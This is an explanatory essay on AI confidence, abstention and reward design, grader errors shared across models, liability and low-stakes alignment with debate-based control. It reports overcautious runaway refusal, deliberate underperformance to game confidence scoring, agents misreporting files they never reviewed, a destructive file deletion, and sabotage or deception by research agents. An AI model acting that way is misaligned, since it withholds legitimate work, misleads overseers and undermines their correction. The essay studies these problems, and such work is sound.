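Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so stating the rule had some effect even without training on it during the experiment.

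With a penalty of 1 for each error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

In one safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. This raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 at a stated penalty of 1. Under ordinary grading, with no rule in the prompt, it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

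Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained more as the stated confidence threshold for answering rose. But at a threshold of about 46%, it abstained on half the questions where it was 80% confident, though the rule called for answering all of them.

A model that abstains more often is not necessarily weighing the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the penalty from 1 to 9, changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold slightly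 reduced abstention.

The models may have been unsure how likely they were to be right, so Moon also gave them a probability that their answer was correct. The threshold still barely affected whether they answered. Raising a fine would do little to deter a mechanic who knew the odds of being fined but ignored the amount. Newer and larger models may respond better, as the leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did, but that study did not separate the size of the penalty from the wording in the same way.

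### Training models to decline

Training a model on the penalty might work where announcing the penalty does not. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5 models on this kind of scoring. The questions were a mixture of easy and hard, and a model that answered all of them would lose points on average.

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stopped answering almost at once. On 500 easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

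The penalties on hard questions also taught the model to decline easy ones, because the same parameters governed the decision to answer both kinds. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a comparison run, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Recovery was difficult because a model that almost never answers produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce. The pull towards the original model, which should have limited the change, weakened at the same time. The average reward rose towards 0 as the model stopped losing reward, so a developer watching it would have seen an improvement. A model with seven billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and began to recover only after more than 6,000 updates.

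Che and colleagues also show that a common form of training can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. It scores a group of attempts, then divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the wrong answer is 2.63 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.99, so its adjusted score is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, those figures are 0.88 and 0.33, and the adjusted score is again −2.65. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore rewards the model for answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 75%.

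Che and colleagues name two projects that reduced false answers without causing runaway refusal, and suggest that the projects' training questions may have been easy enough for answering to be worthwhile on average. Both used a penalty of 1. One of them, *TIAR* (2026), also adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. Abstaining earns 1 when every attempt to answer fails and loses 1 when every attempt succeeds.

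*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) takes a similar approach to training agents that search for information. The reward for refusing is higher on questions the agent is unlikely to answer correctly, and it falls if the agent refuses too often within a batch. These rules serve the same purpose as the duty to treat in Chen and colleagues' model, where liability could otherwise lead experts to turn away difficult cases.

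Wording can also heavily affect what a model learns about declining. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%.

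Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the extra sentence still undid the effect. A model can therefore appear to have learned a rule about confidence, yet stop following it after a harmless change to the request. This training used examples instead of penalties, so it does not show what the model would have learned from penalties.

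### Paying for an honest report

A developer can also avoid training the model on whether to answer, and instead have it report how likely its work is to be right. If one score covers both the work and the report, disclosing a gap may lower the reward. With separate scores, an agent can lose points for skipping 40 records and still earn points for reporting that it skipped them.

Che and colleagues had the model answer every question and attach a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward was

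*α* × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the value of being correct. The last part uses the squared error that scored the forecasting models, so an honest report again earns the most.

Paying only for the report would be a mistake. An honest report is worth more when the result is easier to predict, and a model can make its result predictable by answering badly on purpose:

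| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for the honest report alone | With 2 points for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2.71 |

If only the confidence report were scored, a model with a 40% chance of being right would gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. A mechanic could do the same by adding oil to every broken engine and admitting on the bill that this won't fix it. Che and colleagues prove that better answers always get a higher reward when *α* is above 1, and they used 2.

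The smaller model's accuracy on the training mixture rose from 43% to 69%. The developers can apply a threshold to the model's reported confidence after training, and the share of questions that passed it rose from 47% to about 80%. The average squared error of its reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the larger model ended with 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

These confidence reports came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, and the researchers did not test whether the model would give the same figure in words. Every question also had a short answer that a program could check.

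Training models to state their confidence has had mixed results. Moon trained two models to state the probability that their answers were right, using examples instead of rewards. In two of three runs, one model gave 29% for almost every answer. The other model learned to vary its figures, and answering only when its stated probability exceeded 75% scored better than always abstaining. OpenAI had earlier tried rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its later models still misreported most of the file reviews they had not completed.

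Even an accurate confidence report needs a sensible threshold. Moon converted one kind of confidence score into probabilities using questions from one collection, then applied a 75% threshold to questions from another. The models answered 29% of the new questions and scored lower than if they had always abstained. A coding assistant calibrated on short programming problems could make the same mistake with a sales report.

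Training can also reward a model for overstating its confidence that a repair is complete, because the grader can score its reports only against the failures that people find. Suppose a repair has a 60% chance of being complete, and half of incomplete repairs fail in a way that somebody notices. Then 80% of repairs will be recorded as successes, made up of the 60% that are complete and half of the other 40%. Training will therefore reward the model for reporting 80% confidence instead of 60%.

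## Which failures escape every later check?

The shop owner could still find the missing refunds by comparing the sales report with the bank's records. Even a careful later check misses other failures or finds them too late. A user may never learn what a better answer would have achieved, a grader may make the same mistake as the model it checks, and some harm can't be repaired by the time anyone confirms it.

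### Advice that nobody compares with an alternative

Suppose the owner asks a chatbot how to raise profits, and it recommends raising prices by 5%. Profits rise from $100,000 to $104,000 a year, and the owner is pleased. Closing on Mondays, when the shop loses money, would have raised profits to $112,000, but the owner never tries it. The weaker advice cost the owner $8,000 a year, but the shop's accounts don't show the loss.

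Undertreatment goes unnoticed here, although the standard payoff table assumes that it will be detected. The owner sees $104,000 and has no other figure to compare it with. Good and poor advice are equally unlikely to draw a complaint, so no penalty can deter poor advice.

A developer could contact every user after three months instead of waiting for complaints. This would reveal failures that users can recognise but have not looked for, such as the missing refunds. It would still miss the Monday closing, because the owner would truthfully answer that profits had risen.

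An expert reviewer can supply the missing alternative. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice significantly higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. But they judged the advice without seeing what happened to people who took it, so their rankings are forecasts, like the ratings customers gave before learning whether their television had 8K resolution.

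Reviewers also need to know what would have happened without the AI model. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a paper on clinics in Nairobi, case records included the patient's notes from before the clinician used an AI tool, the tool's response and the final notes. A reviewer with all three can see what the tool changed, but not how the patient would have fared without it.

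Only a randomised comparison measures that difference, and only on average, because nobody can observe the same shop in the same year with and without the price rise. If many shops are randomly assigned different advice, the difference between the groups' average profits estimates the effect of the advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports such a comparison among 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The conversations had temporarily lowered their well-being, and at the follow-up it was no higher than the control group's.

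People took GPT-4o's advice, but it did them no measurable good beyond that of a chat about hobbies. Reading the conversations would not have revealed this, because the advice was acceptable by professional standards. Licensed professionals, such as clinicians and careers coaches, wrote grading rules and rated sample answers, and the researchers then trained a small model on the ratings to flag harmful advice. After people had reviewed the flagged messages, only 0.09% of what GPT-4o wrote counted as potentially harmful.

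The trial does not show that the advice was poor. If the nine groups were equal in size, the control group had about 256 people, and a simple comparison would often miss a benefit smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even in the control group, 59.5% reported following some advice. A randomised trial can compare only the alternatives it includes, and no group in this one consulted a human professional, so it cannot show whether a professional would have done better.

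It also provides very little training signal, because an average over hundreds of people doesn't identify which conversations deserved a lower reward. But the average can help a developer choose between versions of a model. People whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not.

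### Mistakes the grader shares

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer about Colombian law might ask a second chatbot to check it. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So if the second chatbot is also wrong, it will usually confirm the first one's answer.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

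The pattern is not peculiar to one country's law. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Rate if they picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

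Some of this agreement probably reflects tempting wrong options that would also mislead people, but the cause makes little difference to grading. If a model and its grader both get the same 20% of questions wrong, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the grader accepts wrong answers to 12% of all questions.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. They found that each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

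Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. Using a judge from another company helps only a little. With the other measured factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on HuggingFace, than models from different companies.

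Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if they erred independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

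Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models score higher and are also more similar to good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%.

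Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown correlation, not causation, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They also found that larger models trained on labels from smaller ones improved most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

#### What shared errors do to liability

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, applies these findings to professional firms that use AI models and promise to pay if their work fails. The client has to prove the failure, and may use another AI model to look for it. Bauer writes the chance of proving a failure as

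*θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*).

Here *θ*₀ is the chance of proof with an independent checker, *κ* is the probability that a failure is an error common to models, and *ξ* is the probability that the checker shares such an error and so misses it.

For the client to recover the whole loss on average, the promised payment has to equal the loss divided by the chance of proof. With *θ*₀ at 0.85, this gives:

| Common share (*κ*) | Checker's sharing (*ξ*) | Chance of proof | Payment needed, as a multiple of the loss |
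|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

The firm may not have assets worth twice the loss, and a court may refuse to enforce a payment that far above the loss. Bauer puts the enforceable multiple in the United States at about 1, which would rule out full compensation even with an independent checker.

Better evidence does not remove the effect of sharing. Even if *θ*₀ rose to 1, the chance of proof in the third row would be only 0.60. Bauer therefore proposes that the reviewing model should not share a provider, training data or underlying parameters with the model under review. Kim and colleagues found a small difference between same-company and other pairs, which suggests that changing the provider would achieve only part of this separation.

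*Three Ceilings* is a working paper by Bauer, who heads a compliance and strategy firm and is preparing a book on the subject. He has not estimated the parameters, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. His starting value of 0.6 for *κ* is the Helm agreement rate, which he treats as an order of magnitude because it measures how often two models agree when both fail, not the share of errors common to models. He also cites a study of 50 models that found real differences between them.

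Bauer exempts deterministic checks, such as compiling a program, verifying a formal proof or reconciling accounts with an independent ledger. Comparing the sales report with the bank's records is one such check, because the bank's total does not depend on how any language model treats refunds.

In training, shared errors are harder to offset than the formula suggests. If detection in the earlier audit example fell from 60% to 36%, the same proportional fall as from 0.85 to 0.51, the penalty needed would rise from 2.7 to 4.8. That calculation treats all shallow outputs alike. A client can recover an unproved loss through larger payments for other failures, but a model learns from each kind of output separately. A larger penalty would therefore discourage the shallow outputs that the grader detects but leave the full reward for those it misses.

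### Harm that a correction cannot undo

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to free up space on the shop's computer, and the agent deletes the only copy of three years of sales records. The owner notices the same day and confirms what happened from the agent's log. The developer can penalise the deletion and make it less likely in future, but that doesn't restore the records.

For a developer whose agents do millions of jobs, such losses may still be small in total. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines when it is enough to correct a model after it makes errors. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the model.

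He argues that developers can then train on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate dangerous ones. The model may handle a new kind of task badly until retraining corrects the problem. Because each mistake is small, the total harm done while the model learns is also small.

More formally, let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

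*ρk*√*T*.

If the worst decision costs $100 and retraining lags by 50 decisions, this comes to $5 million over a million decisions (taking the constant as 1), or $5 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $50 million, or 50 cents per decision. But if a single decision could cost $1 billion, the figure for a million decisions would be $50 trillion, which is too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

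A bound of this form has been proved for simple models but not for the neural networks behind today's AI. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes that the reward correctly measures each decision's value. He concedes that developers cannot fully achieve this, partly because some results take years to appear.

An expert's ability to pay also limits liability. A garage that can lose at most 12 faces the same penalty whether its bad repair costs the driver 12 or 12,000. A developer can deduct any amount of reward, but the deduction compensates nobody and works only if the developer can still retrain the model. Christiano's condition therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people.

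A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, things can go badly wrong one piece at a time if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing. Retraining corrects only errors that lower the reward, so it would miss advice that nobody compared with an alternative and mistakes that the grader shares.

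#### Can developers rely on low stakes?

The most detailed case for relying on the condition is a plan to create it deliberately. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and sends out only a report, after which the developers reset the data centre. Throughout, they keep training the agent with debates in which a second AI system looks for flaws in its work.

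The argument assumes that every error the debates miss does as much harm as possible, so it depends on how many such errors sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them, about 20, are bad. If faking a convincing research result takes 100 bad actions, a run is very unlikely to contain enough of them, but if it takes only ten, the argument fails because a typical run contains more than that.

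Buhl and colleagues list several ways the argument could fail. Training may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions. The agent may also add misleading statements that are not strictly false, or coordinate across runs despite the resets. They do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument, and they expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet the low-stakes condition. They mainly hope that earlier systems will meet it and can help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

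*If AI Alignment Is Only as Hard as Building the Steam Engine* argues against relying on learning from mistakes. When a steam engine failed, the machine broke and at worst the driver died, so other engineers could try again. If developers make a comparable mistake with an AI system far more capable than people, the essay argues, everyone dies. The analogy does not establish that such a mistake would be fatal, but if it would be, a long record of successfully correcting weaker systems is reassuring only to the extent that the lessons apply to more capable ones.

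A later reviewer of Christiano's essay was more optimistic and considered the low-stakes problem mostly solved. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that claimed to have reviewed files they never opened, since few tasks have lower stakes or are easier to check. The reviewer thought the remaining danger came mainly from AI systems that deceive their developers and then act abruptly and irreversibly.

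For high-stakes work, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking actions before the agent takes them. The agent would propose several actions, and the debate would assess them. The researchers think this would help but not be enough by itself, because a bad action that passed the check could still do unlimited harm. On the shop's computer, the agent would have to propose deleting the records before doing so, and a second system could point out that no other copy existed.
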